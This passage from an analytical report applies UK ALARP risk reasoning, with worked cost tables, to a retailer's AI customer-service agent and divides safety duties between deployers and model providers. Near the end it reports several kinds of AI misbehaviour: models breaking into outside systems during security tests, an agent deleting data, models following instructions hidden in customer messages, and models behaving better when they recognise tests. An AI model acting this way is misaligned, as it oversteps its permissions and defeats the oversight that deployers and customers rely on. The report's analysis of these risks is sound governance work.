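The numbers also support that order. If the guardrail misses 55 per cent of this agent's mistakes instead of 10 per cent, £11,000 of harm remains and removing the tool costs less than it saves. The firm's excuse for keeping the tool depends on a miss rate that is hard to measure and may change with the next model update, a problem that removing the tool avoids.

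For the same reason, adding a guardrail shouldn't be grounds for widening an agent's permissions. OpenAI's documentation describes Auto-review as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant," meaning that the reviewer changes but the sandbox stays the same.

Replacing human reviewers with a guardrail model can itself be an improvement. Among coding sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode, although the two groups may have differed in other ways. But a firm that replaces its reviewers is removing an existing control, so it first has to show that the guardrail catches at least as many planted errors as they do. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. For the retailer, the nearest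 equivalent is probably a change to the email address on a customer's account.

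## Weighing the measures in a worked example

The retailer has to choose among narrower permissions, a guardrail and human review, and each one changes how much harm is left for the others to prevent. This example uses invented figures for one year of 200,000 requests. Before the retailer adds any of these measures, the agent would cause this much expected harm to others:

| Harm | Calculation | Expected harm a year |
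|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions, such as refusing a refund that is due | 1,000 at £40 | £40,000 |
| Single disclosures of a customer's record | 20 at £500 | £10,000 |
| Bulk exposure of 4,000 records | 1 in 50 chance of £2 million | £40,000 |
| Total | | £90,000 |

The £500 for a disclosure lies between the £250 awarded in Driver and the £1,250 that each pension scheme member claimed in Farley. Multiplying it by 4,000 people gives £2 million. The 1 in 50 chance is a guess about an accident the retailer has never had. The figures leave out takeovers that ruin a customer, because the agent can't change the details of accounts with saved cards.

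### Each measure by itself

The retailer considers four measures. It could confine the agent to the current customer's record, add a guardrail, have employees approve the riskiest 5 per cent of actions, or have them approve every action.

| Measure | Cost a year | Harm prevented | Cost ÷ harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confine record access | £15,000 | 95% of disclosure and bulk harm: £47,500 | 0.32 |
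| Guardrail | £10,000 | 40% of wrong-action harm: £16,000 | 0.63 |
| Review the riskiest 5% of actions | £15,000 | 60% of half the wrong-action harm: £12,000 | 1.25 |
| Review every action | £300,000 | 60% of wrong-action harm: £24,000 | 12.5 |

The retailer has already set disproportion factors of 3 for wrong actions and 5 for disclosures, so it must adopt each of the first three measures when they are judged separately. Confining record access and adding a guardrail both cost less than the harm they prevent, so the retailer would have to adopt them whatever factor it had set. It does not have to review every action, and would not have to even with a factor of 10.

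Few firms publish what such controls cost, so the retailer can check only some of these figures. Each review takes five minutes and costs £1.50 at £18 an hour. UKOPA uses £20 an hour for pipeline technicians in a worked example, but warns that all the costs in it are fictional. At a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, employees would review about 4,400 guardrail alarms a year, costing about £6,600 of the guardrail's £10,000. The remaining £3,400 looks sufficient for software, since Anthropic has stopped charging for its own guardrail's tokens on several plans.

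The catch rates are less certain than the costs. Most published tests of guardrails found catch rates above 40 per cent, but this guardrail may make some of the same mistakes as the agent. The 60 per cent catch rate for reviewers is far higher than the 13.6 per cent of Anthropic's testers who rejected a dangerous command, so the retailer needs to check it by planting errors for reviewers to find.

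### How order and savings change the answer

The ratio of 1.25 for reviewing the riskiest actions applies when there is no guardrail. If the retailer installs the guardrail first, £24,000 of wrong-action harm remains. The riskiest actions account for £12,000 of that, and reviewers prevent 60 per cent of this £12,000, or £7,200. The review still costs £15,000, so its ratio rises to 2.08.

The review also stops some refunds to people who have no claim. If this saves the retailer £4,000, the net cost is £11,000 and the ratio falls to 1.53.

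| How the retailer assesses the review | Ratio | Factor of 1 | Factor of 2 | Factor of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the guardrail, ignoring savings | 1.25 | May refuse | Required | Required |
| After the guardrail, ignoring savings | 2.08 | May refuse | May refuse | Required |
| After the guardrail, subtracting savings | 1.53 | May refuse | Required | Required |

With a factor of 2, a manager who dislikes the review could avoid it by installing the guardrail first and leaving out the savings. The retailer's factor of 3 gives the same result in every row.

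It is well known in the offshore industry that considering a cheap measure first can make a better one look too expensive. For such cases, Oil & Gas UK's *Guidance on Risk Related Decision Making* (2014) suggests considering how certain each measure's effect is and where the measure sits in the hierarchy of controls.

The effect can be very large. In another of UKOPA's examples, the ratio is 24.9 for relaying a pipeline with thicker pipe and 10.1 for laying protective slabs over the existing pipe. Choosing the thicker pipe instead of the slabs would cost another £15,625 a year and prevent only about £79 more harm, a ratio of almost 200.

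The retailer also needs a rule for which savings to subtract from a measure's cost. When HSE assesses proposed regulations, it subtracts savings such as avoided damage and lower running costs. It does not subtract gains in reputation, avoided civil damages or lower insurance premiums, unless the insurer ties the lower premium directly to the measure. Under this rule, mistaken refunds that the retailer no longer pays would count, but sales protected by a filter for embarrassing remarks would not, so the filter would look even less worthwhile than it did earlier.

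### Comparing combinations

HSE's guidance for inspectors of major hazards deals with the problem of order by requiring every option or combination to be compared with the same baseline. NOPSEMA, Australia's offshore safety regulator, similarly expects operators to show that their controls for an accident reduce the risk to ALARP collectively. For wrong actions, the retailer's baseline is an agent with no guardrail and no review. The safest combination comes first, as ONR recommends:

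| Combination | Cost | Harm prevented | Harm left | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail and review of every action | £310,000 | £30,400 | £9,600 | 10.2 |
| Review of every action | £300,000 | £24,000 | £16,000 | 12.5 |
| Guardrail and review of the riskiest 5% | £25,000 | £23,200 | £16,800 | 1.08 |
| Guardrail | £10,000 | £16,000 | £24,000 | 0.63 |
| Review of the riskiest 5% | £15,000 | £12,000 | £28,000 | 1.25 |

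The retailer works down the table until it reaches a combination it can't refuse. With a factor of 3, it may refuse the first two combinations but must adopt the guardrail together with the review of the riskiest actions. A factor of 2 would lead to the same choice, whichever measure the engineers install first.

This method also has a weakness, because an expensive measure can look better when it is assessed together with a cheap one. Reviewing every action has a ratio of 12.5 alone, but 10.2 with the guardrail. The retailer should therefore also check how much cost each step up the table adds and how much more harm it prevents. With the guardrail in place, moving from reviewing the riskiest 5 per cent of actions to reviewing all of them costs another £285,000 and prevents another £7,200 of harm. The ratio for that step is about 40, so the retailer is right to refuse it.

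With a factor of 2 and no savings, the two checks would disagree about reviewing the riskiest actions. The combination passes at 1.08, but the review's own ratio after the guardrail is 2.08, which narrowly fails. This is too close to 2 to decide by arithmetic alone. UKOPA treats a ratio of 10.1 against a factor of 10 as borderline, and tells the operator to check that all its assumptions are adequate and err towards safety before refusing the measure. The retailer should probably keep the review, since the presumption under the test is that it will adopt a measure.

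### Varying the uncertain figures

HSE's checklist, in UKOPA's copy, warns that some inputs may be wrong by a factor of 3 or more. A ratio that exceeds the disproportion factor by less than that isn't a compelling reason to refuse a measure, unless the firm has already used the most cautious values. The ratio for reviewing every action passes this check because, at 12.5, it is more than four times the retailer's disproportion factor of 3.

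The result for the review of the riskiest actions is more sensitive to the table's assumptions, which are that the guardrail is in place and that the retailer saves more when more harm is prevented.

| What changes | Harm prevented | Ratio after savings | With a factor of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | £7,200 | 1.5 | Required |
| Reviewers tend to miss the same errors as the guardrail | £4,800 | 2.6 | Required |
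| The agent makes twice as many wrong actions | £14,400 | 0.5 | Required |
| The agent makes half as many wrong actions | £3,600 | 3.6 | Above the factor |
| Each review takes ten minutes | £7,200 | 3.6 | Above the factor |

In the second row, reviewers still catch 60 per cent of all wrong actions but only 40 per cent of those the guardrail misses, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. A false claim that passes the guardrail may also look valid to a reviewer. Reviewers may also trust an action more if they can see the guardrail approved it. The retailer can reduce this problem by hiding the guardrail's verdict, and measure it by planting errors the guardrail has missed.

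The last two rows exceed the factor only slightly, so under HSE's checklist they would not be a compelling case for dropping the review. The retailer could try reviewing fewer actions first.

The chance of bulk exposure is the least certain figure, but it hardly affects the decision to confine record access. Even if bulk exposure were impossible, confining access would prevent £9,500 of harm from single disclosures, at a ratio of 1.6. The guess matters more for the next measure the retailer could add, a cut-off that disconnects the agent from the database if it opens records unusually fast. Confining access reduces the chance of bulk exposure from 1 in 50 to 1 in 1,000 a year, which leaves £2,000 of expected harm. The cut-off would cost £12,000 a year, including an engineer on call, and would work nine times in ten.

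| Chance of bulk exposure before access is confined | Harm the cut-off prevents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | £180 | 67 |
| 1 in 50 | £1,800 | 6.7 |
| 3 in 50 | £5,400 | 2.2 |
| 1 in 5 | £18,000 | 0.7 |

The best guess gives a ratio of 6.7, above the factor of 5 for disclosures, so the cut-off is not required. It would be required if the chance were three times higher. The ratio is just as sensitive to the number of people exposed. If a leak reached all 100,000 customers instead of 4,000, the harm would be 25 times greater and the ratio would fall to about 0.3.

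More calculation won't help when the likelihood of an event is very uncertain. In such cases, HSE assumes the event will happen and concentrates on its consequences. Oil & Gas UK likewise recommends replacing uncertain analysis with cautious assumptions, even if a measure's cost then appears grossly disproportionate. It limits this to hazards for which there is some evidence, since otherwise a firm would have to guard against anything it could imagine. A fault that mixes up customers' records is a realistic hazard for an agent that reads them all day, so the retailer should install the cut-off.

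### Checking the residual risk against the bands

With access confined and the cut-off, guardrail and review in place, the agent would still take 420 wrong actions a year, costing customers £16,800. It would also disclose roughly one customer's record a year.

The retailer's upper limit for losses that it does not repay is £20,000 a year. The residual loss is below that, but 20 per cent more wrong actions would push it above the limit. Oil & Gas UK requires the margin below a limit to be significantly larger than the uncertainty in the estimate. The retailer therefore hasn't shown that this risk is tolerable.

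It has also overlooked checking a 2 per cent sample of finished cases, which would cost £6,000 a year. If the checks uncovered repeated faults and led the retailer to repay half of the remaining losses, they would prevent £8,400 of harm, giving a ratio of cost to harm prevented of about 0.7. The repayments don't count as a cost. ALARP required this measure from the start, but the check against the bands revealed it.

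Sampling reduces the unrepaid losses to £8,400. The retailer can also reduce the uncertainty in this figure with a trial of 10,000 requests, in which it would expect about 21 wrong actions. That is enough to estimate the rate of wrong actions to within roughly 50 per cent, so even the high end of the range of losses would be well below £20,000.

The other bands need separate checks:

- **Delayed money.** If 1 in 20 of the wrong actions left a customer more than £50 short for over a week, the exposed customer's chance would be about 1 in 190 a year. That is tolerable, because the upper limit is 1 in 100.
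- **Single disclosures.** One a year is within the "handful" that the retailer treats as broadly acceptable for ordinary orders. The stricter rules for sensitive facts and for customers in danger still apply.
- **Bulk exposure.** The band rules out a fault that exposes customers in bulk, but it doesn't give an acceptable probability, so the retailer has to choose one. The cut-off reduces the chance from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 a year. HSE's limit for an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site is 1 in 5,000, so 1 in 10,000 seems defensible for a much less serious event.

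A single decision on an offshore installation seldom changes the total risk much, so Oil & Gas UK expects the tolerability limits to affect few decisions. The limits matter more for this agent, because confining its access to records removes more than half of the total expected harm.

### When every measure is ALARP but the agent should not launch

Suppose the managers now want the agent to change the details of accounts with saved cards as well. Despite all the controls, impostors would gain control of ten accounts a year. One victim in 20 would permanently lose £5,000, and the others would get their money back, so the expected loss is £2,500 a year.

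The only control left is to take this task away from the agent and have employees check each customer's photo ID. At £4 for each of 10,000 changes, that would cost £40,000 a year. Even if it stopped every takeover, the ratio would be 16, which is more than three times the retailer's factor of 5 and above the factor of 10 that HSE's inspectors used at the edge of the unacceptable region. The retailer may therefore refuse the control under ALARP.

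The agent would still ruin one customer every two years on average, but the retailer's limit is one every ten years. The exposed customer's chance of ruin would be 1 in 8,000 a year, five times the upper limit. The retailer therefore can't launch this version, even though it has adopted every reasonably practicable measure.

ONR treats nuclear sites in much the same way. It generally expects a new facility to meet its upper limits as a minimum. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, now withdrawn, took a slightly different position for chemical sites. Under it, a firm can't demonstrate ALARP for an intolerable risk and must reduce the risk almost regardless of cost. Under either position, the retailer has to pay the £40,000 to leave these changes to employees, or go without the agent.

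### The agent's benefits and the employees it replaces

The agent could save up to £800,000 a year in staff time. The five measures the retailer has adopted would cost £58,000, about 7 per cent of that. Managers may still ask whether the saving should count in the agent's favour when they weigh each measure.

Lost profit is a valid cost of a control, so if a control sends 2,000 requests back to employees, the retailer can count the £8,000 it no longer saves. It can't set the whole £800,000 saving against the harm to customers, because a large saving elsewhere doesn't make a cheap control any less practicable.

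Wider benefits are even harder to include. HM Treasury suggests government may have an important role in deciding whether the benefits of a new technology justify its risks. A firm has a narrower task. In HSE's example, a railway operator that raises its fares need not consider whether some passengers will switch to driving, which is more dangerous, because the operator doesn't control the other reasons for their choice. By the same reasoning, the retailer can't count keeping customers away from a competitor's worse agent as a benefit.

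Employees' errors belong in the comparison as a starting point, because HSE normally begins an ALARP assessment with the present situation in the dutyholder's business. At this retailer, employees cause £20,000 a year in unrepaid losses and expose 20 customers' records, which adds £10,000. The total of £30,000 is a third of the £90,000 of harm that the agent would cause without the added measures.

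The bands rule out launching that more harmful agent, since £40,000 of losses from wrong actions is twice the upper limit. Comparing costs alone would allow the launch, because not launching, treated as a measure, would prevent £60,000 of extra harm but cost up to £800,000 in lost savings, about 13 times as much.

With all five measures, the agent's expected harm falls to about £9,100, less than a third of the harm employees cause. Being less harmful than employees is no reason to omit controls. Before sampling, the agent's losses from wrong actions were £16,800, already below the employees' £20,000. Sampling prevents £8,400 of that harm for £6,000, but it would appear to prevent nothing if only harm above the employees' level counted.

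The lower total also doesn't show that bulk exposure is a new kind of harm. An employee who opens one record at a time is very unlikely to expose 4,000 of them, so the retailer still has to justify the risk of bulk exposure separately.

### What the written decision should record

No law requires a dutyholder to produce a specific document showing that a risk is ALARP, but ONR expects written evidence and notes that a court would ask for it. Oil & Gas UK recommends recording why each option was adopted or rejected, partly to help whoever has to change the decision later. OEUK's successor document, *Guidance on Risk-Related Decision Making*, also covers documenting key judgements.

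For the retailer, the record could contain:

| Entry | What the retailer would write |
|---|---|
| Baseline | The agent before the added measures, and the harm that employees cause now |
| Factors and bands | 3 for wrong actions and 5 for disclosures, the limits in each band, and the date it set them |
| Options | Every measure and combination considered, starting with the safest |
| Evidence | The source of each figure, with guesses such as the 1 in 50 chance labelled as guesses |
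| Measures adopted | The five measures, who is responsible for each, and when it must be working |
| Measures refused | Review of every action, because it would cost another £285,000 to prevent another £7,200 of harm |
| Sensitivity | The figures that would change a decision, such as how many of the guardrail's misses the reviewers catch |
| Residual risk | What remains, which customers bear it, and how they can report a mistake |
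| Decision | Who approved the launch, who disagreed and why, and what would trigger a review |

The record should also give the order in which the retailer will introduce the measures. ONR accepts that a dutyholder may introduce a quick, simple measure first and a more complete one later. If the retailer installs its guardrail in a week but needs three months to set up the review, someone may argue in the meantime that the guardrail has made the review unnecessary. The record should therefore state that the retailer assessed both against the same baseline and approved them together. Dropping the review later should then count as removing a control.

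## Dividing the duty between deployers and model providers

The retailer can take every measure in its record by itself, but only the model provider can retrain the model. A better model might prevent many of the wrongful refusals that the retailer's reviewers now have to catch, but the provider has no dealings with the retailer's customers.

### Who controls what

HSE starts from the principle that whoever creates a risk is best placed to control it. The deployer and the model provider both create an agent's risk, so each should be responsible for the part it controls. ONR expects a dutyholder to assess foreseeable risks within its control or influence, including risks from outside its business if it can reduce them. By analogy, the retailer can't ignore a fault in the model just because another company trained it, since the retailer can still choose a different model or give the agent less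 to do.

| Who can act | Measures |
|---|---|
| Only the model provider | Change how it trains the model, make the model better at resisting hidden instructions, warn customers before a new version |
| Only the deployer | Choose the task, limit the records and payments the agent can reach, provide human reviewers, repay customers |
| Either | Run a guardrail model, test for common failures, watch for misuse, keep logs, suspend the agent |

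Measures that either company could take are easy to miss because each may assume the other is taking them. The retailer might rely on the provider's filters to stop impostors, even though those filters check only for requests about weapons and malware. The retailer should record which company is responsible for each shared measure and exactly what the measure covers.

An agent deployment often involves more than two companies. In the PocketOS accident, Anthropic supplied the model, Cursor supplied the agent, PocketOS created the digital key, and Railway decided how long to keep deleted data. Any of the four could probably have made the accident less likely or less harmful.

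It can also be hard to tell which party caused a failure. If wrongful refusals suddenly double, the cause could be a new model version, a badly worded refund policy or a fault in the order database. The retailer can rerun the failed cases on the old and new versions with the same instructions and data. If only the new version fails, the provider's change is the likely cause. This test requires detailed logs and continued access to the old version, so the retailer should arrange both before launch.

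### How the Health and Safety at Work Act divides duties

British safety law gives each company its own duty, and the duties can overlap. If a retailer's scheduling agent postpones a forklift's brake repair, the retailer's duty under section 2 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* covers its warehouse staff, and its duty under section 3 covers anyone else at risk, such as a visiting delivery driver. Buying the agent from a reputable company may help the retailer show that it took reasonable care, but the retailer still has both duties.

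Section 6 adds duties for anyone who designs, manufactures, imports or supplies an "article for use at work". If the scheduling agent is such an article, its supplier's duties would look roughly like this:

| Duty in section 6 | What it could mean for the scheduling agent |
|---|---|
| Make the article safe by design, so far as is reasonably practicable | Prevent the agent from postponing urgent brake repairs |
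| Carry out the testing this requires | Test it on busy weeks with urgent repairs outstanding |
| Give customers adequate information about its tested use and the conditions for safe use | Tell them that the tests covered forklifts but not passenger lifts |
| Send revised information when a serious risk becomes known, so far as is reasonably practicable | Warn them that a new version sometimes loses repair requests |

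The duty to send revised information suits AI agents particularly well, because both the model and what people know about its faults keep changing.

Section 6 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* also limits suppliers' duties to matters within their control and excludes risks that nobody could reasonably foresee. A supplier needn't repeat someone else's tests if it is reasonable to rely on the results.

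A customer can take over part of the supplier's duty by promising in writing to take specified steps that will make the article safe. If the retailer promises that an engineer will approve every postponed brake repair, the supplier is relieved of its duty of safe design to the extent that is reasonable given the terms of the promise, but it must still provide information. A line in the supplier's standard terms making the customer "responsible for safe use" would probably not count, because it doesn't specify any steps.

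An importer can't use a customer's promise, or its own lack of control, to avoid responsibility for what a foreign designer or manufacturer did. People in Britain therefore have a company that British law can hold responsible when the equipment comes from abroad, as many AI models do.

### Whether a hosted model is an article

In May 2018 a member of the House of Lords asked whether section 6 applied to AI software that controls machines, designs equipment or supports decisions affecting people's safety. The government answered in June that section 6 "applies to artificial intelligence and machine learning software" and that the designer, manufacturer, importer or supplier must develop tests sufficient to show that the product is safe (Parallel Parliament, *Question to the Department for Work and Pensions*).

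The answer is useful evidence of the government's view, but it doesn't bind a court. The Act's definitions, in *General interpretation of Part I*, don't mention software. They define an article for use at work as "plant" designed for people to use or operate at work, or a component of such plant. Plant includes machinery, equipment and appliances. Software built into a forklift fits this definition fairly easily as a component, but a scheduling program on an office computer is a harder case.

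A hosted model is even harder to classify because it runs on the provider's computers, and the retailer only sends it text and receives text back. The Act defines supply as sale, lease, hire or hire-purchase, and the retailer never takes possession of the model. A lawyer could argue that paying for access resembles hiring equipment, which HSE confirms is within section 6, but the provider could reply that it sells a service. The 2018 answer didn't address hosted models, which were much less important then.

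Section 3 is another possible basis for a duty, because it doesn't depend on supplying an article. Running a hosted model is part of the provider's business, so a provider operating in Britain might owe a duty to the warehouse staff. This argument appears to be untested, and it would be harder to make against a provider that does all its work abroad.

There is little sign yet that section 6 affects how people buy AI. When a member of the House of Lords later asked the Department for Work and Pensions what testing it had carried out under section 6, the department said it worked closely with other parts of government but described no tests, according to Parallel Parliament. HSE plans to contribute to a government review of product safety law that includes AI, and the review would be a good opportunity to settle the legal position of hosted models.

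### The cost that no deployer counts

Even when the law divides the duty clearly, the result can be wasteful, because each company can count only its own costs. ONR treats two neighbouring nuclear sites the same way, allowing a combined case only if the same legal entity owns both.

The rule stops a company from citing another party's costs as an excuse. But when applied to agents, it also means nobody adds up what thousands of deployers spend or leave undone because of one fault in a shared model.

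Suppose 5,000 firms run agents on the same model, and the model sometimes follows instructions hidden in customers' messages. Each firm could fix this for itself by separating its tools, at a cost of £12,000 a year, or the provider could fix it for all of them by changing how it trains the model, at a cost of £2 million a year. All the firms use a disproportion factor of 3.

| | Serious fault | Milder fault |
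|---|---|---|
| Harm to others at each firm | £5,000 a year | £3,000 a year |
| Each firm's cost ÷ harm prevented | 2.4 | 4 |
| What the firms do | All adopt the control | All may refuse it |
| Total spent by the firms | £60 million | Nothing |
| Total harm left | Nothing | £15 million |
| Provider's cost ÷ harm prevented | 0.08 | 0.13 |

The firms together spend £60 million on the serious fault, which the provider could repair for £2 million. The milder fault costs customers £15 million a year, even though every firm has passed the ALARP test. The provider's repair is cheap in both cases, but no firm includes it in its calculation because no firm can carry it out.

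If the provider only halved the serious fault, £2,500 of harm would remain at each firm, and the firm's own control would have a ratio of 4.8. A firm launching a new agent could then refuse the control. If all 5,000 did so, they would save £60 million between them, but customers would suffer £12.5 million a year of harm that the controls would have prevented. The provider should therefore tell deployers how much of the fault remains, so that they don't assume the repair removed it completely.

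There are several ways to make the provider take account of the harm:

| Remedy | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Deployers pay for the repair or move to a provider that has made it | A small firm has little bargaining power, and the customers who are harmed have no say |
| Regulation | The provider has a duty to count harm across all its deployers | Somebody has to estimate the harm from thousands of different uses |
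| Liability | The provider pays for harm it could have prevented | People rarely claim for small losses, and the cause may be hard to prove |
| Shared standards | The repair becomes good practice that every buyer can ask for | Agreement is slow, and providers may influence the standard |

Liability would probably achieve least for the milder fault. A loss of £3,000 at each firm might mean 100 customers losing £30 each, and few of them would sue. Regulation or a shared standard would deal with the whole £15 million at once.

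Contracts can do more than the table of costs suggests, because a deployer controls its choice of model. If another provider's model lacks the milder fault and costs the retailer £4,000 a year more, switching has a ratio of about 1.3. Under a factor of 3, the retailer must switch unless the other model is worse in some other way. If enough firms switched, the first provider would have a commercial reason to spend the £2 million. But firms can do this only if they know which models have the fault.

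### How health care divides the work

The NHS in England has two matching safety standards for health software. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the hospital or other organisation that uses the software. Each appoints a clinical safety officer, keeps a hazard log and writes a safety case. The manufacturer gives its safety case to the hospital, which then assesses the risks in its own setting.

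For an AI tool that writes up a doctor's consultation, the manufacturer would assess how often the tool confuses drugs with similar names, and the hospital would assess whether its doctors have time to check the notes before they enter a patient's record. Neither could do the other's assessment well. NHS England has been reviewing both standards, so their details may change. The division seems sound, though, and the retailer could copy much of it. It could ask the provider for a list of known hazards and record beside each one what the retailer has done about it.

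The paired standards don't settle who pays after an incident. In a written answer to the UK Parliament, the government said that clinicians remain responsible for decisions about patient care, but that an incident would probably involve several parties and responsibility would depend on the circumstances. It has asked NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service, to assess how existing liability rules apply to AI. The health service still needs this advice after years of working with paired standards, so a retailer's own contract may well be unclear too.

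### How EU law divides it

The EU AI Act places most duties for a high-risk system on its provider, which may be a different company from the provider of the underlying model. Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and store any logs under its control for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a serious risk, it must suspend use and tell the provider.

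Article 25 moves the provider's duties to a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. If the retailer bought a general office agent and used it to screen job applicants in France, the retailer would become the provider of a high-risk recruitment system, with duties that include reducing risk under Article 9. The original provider would normally have to cooperate and share information, unless it had clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. A sentence in the supplier's terms could therefore leave the retailer with the whole duty and little of the information it needs to fulfil it.

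Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with companies that supply its tools and components. The agreement must set out the information and technical access the provider needs. This is the most useful part of the article for a firm that builds on someone else's model, because it makes disclosure a condition of doing business. The timetable for these rules is uncertain, as it is for the other high-risk rules.

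The Act's separate duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The model's provider must give companies that build on it documentation of its capabilities and limits. Providers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, report serious incidents and reduce "systemic" risks, which are risks large enough to affect society widely. These duties fall on the company that can repair a shared fault. But a fault that costs customers £30 each is unlikely to count as a systemic risk, so the provider might have to document it but not repair it.

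The new EU Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including cloud software, as a product, which avoids the British difficulty over what counts as an article. A person harmed by a defective product can claim from its manufacturer and, in many cases, from the maker of the defective component, without first working out how the two companies should divide the liability. A contract can't remove this right. A retailer that develops an agent for its own use may count as the agent's manufacturer.

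The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work. It would help an injured warehouse worker in Spain, but not a customer who was refused a refund or whose address leaked. It doesn't change British law, but the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, is reviewing whether Britain's 1987 rules on product liability suit digital products and AI.

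### What a deployer can find out

All these divisions assume that the deployer knows what risks it is accepting. Its main source of information is usually the system card, in which the provider describes a new model and the results of its safety tests. A system card can help the retailer choose between models, but it can't show how often the model will misapply the retailer's refund policy, because the provider has never seen that policy.

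Providers also publish frontier safety frameworks, which are policies for managing catastrophic risks such as AI-assisted biological weapons. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI at 33. The median was 18 per cent, and Cohere scored lowest at 8.

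All 12 companies scored below 25 per cent on defining a risk tolerance, the maximum risk the company will accept. Most describe outcomes they want to prevent, and a few give figures. xAI's threshold for misuse is more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. None of the companies combines a severity with a probability, so in HSE's terms they have not said how often they would tolerate an accident of that severity.

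None of the frameworks sets a measurable target for safeguards either, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them. A deployer could use a target like this directly when deciding how much protection to add.

The scores measure what companies have promised in writing, so a company's actual practice could be better or worse than its score. Stelling and colleagues also concede that scoring involves judgement, and disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped write one of the frameworks. Some of the documents have changed since. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

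That report also shows how little of a provider's safety work concerns an ordinary deployer. It runs to more than 80 pages, of which about one page covers the claim about catastrophic harm from customers' use of the models. Most of the argument about precautions concerns models that Anthropic uses internally. But one limitation Anthropic lists does matter to the retailer: models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test could also pass the retailer's trial and do worse with customers.

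Outside reviewers can see more than deployers can. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument that catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers didn't intend, was unlikely. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

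This is a serious problem for a deployer, which has only the public version. A firm that read it carefully could still have trusted Anthropic's monitoring too much. The review also had limits. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions and they didn't change their conclusions.

METR had wider access for two later reviews. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. METR had the right to tell readers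 that the redactions mattered, and it did, but readers still have to take the conclusions largely on trust.

Such reviews can still improve public reports. After reviewing Anthropic's February 2026 report, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update the public version with changes the two had discussed, which a retailer could not have obtained by itself.

Sometimes the provider doesn't know about an incident either. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The search had missed a set of transcripts with internet access, and in August, while assembling material for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident that had happened in January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. Such extensive searches help customers, but the delay shows that a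 contractual promise to report known incidents covers only what the provider has noticed.

### What the contracts provide

Standard contracts leave most of the financial risk with the deployer. In 2025, the business terms of both Anthropic and OpenAI generally limited the provider's liability to roughly what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. If model fees were 5p per request, the retailer would pay £10,000 a year for its 200,000 requests. On the earlier figures, a fault that exposed 4,000 customers' records would cause £2 million of harm. The retailer could recover at most 0.5 per cent of that, even if the provider were entirely to blame.

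A cap like this is common in software contracts, and it is understandable because the provider charges 5p for a request without knowing whether the answer will decide a £10 refund or a £10 million trade. If it had to insure every customer against the worst use, low-risk customers would pay for the risks of the others. But a cap based on fees doesn't reflect the harm to other people. The retailer also shouldn't count a right to compensation from the provider as a control, because compensation covers the retailer's losses, up to £10,000, but doesn't prevent harm.

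Terms on model changes affect safety more directly. In its 2025 documentation, Anthropic promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, while OpenAI published a list of shutdown dates. Both also let business customers ask for a dated version of a model instead of the newest one. Using a dated version prevents sudden changes to the model, although the provider may still alter the filters around it.

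Sixty days is enough for the retailer to repeat a trial of 10,000 past requests, but not to rebuild evidence that took a year of live use to collect, such as the record on changes of email address. That evidence applies only to the old model, so the retailer should plan to restore full human review of those changes whenever its provider retires a model.

A retailer negotiating a contract would probably gain more from better information than from a higher liability cap. It could ask for:

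- notice of changes to the provider's filters as well as to the model
- a period in which the old and new versions are both available
- prompt warning of faults that other deployers have reported
- the results of tests on tasks similar to its own

A small retailer that asks for these may get none of them. A trade association could ask on behalf of hundreds of members. A software company that sells agents to many retailers is in an even better position, because it can test each new model once for all of them.

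### How much each side should carry

In 1970 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. For a fault that recurs across thousands of deployers, that is usually the provider. It can repair the model once for all of them, it has specialists a retailer couldn't afford, and it can spot a pattern in failures that each deployer would see as isolated accidents. Leaving such faults to deployers also gives the worst protection to customers of the least capable firms.

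Deployers should arguably bear more of the duty because they choose what the model can do to people. The provider doesn't know that a wrong answer will close an account, and can't limit the refund tool or phone a customer. The deployer also keeps the savings from the agent, up to £800,000 a year in the retailer's case. If the provider had to pay for every loss, a deployer would have less reason to restrict the agent's permissions, and the provider might forbid useful work that a careful firm could do safely.

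Calabresi's rule is difficult to apply when both sides can reduce the same risk. A model that resists hidden instructions and a refund tool that never receives them work better together than either does alone. Making one company wholly responsible weakens the other's reason to do its part. The Health and Safety at Work Act avoids this by giving the employer and the supplier each a full duty within what they control, which seems the better approach for agents too.

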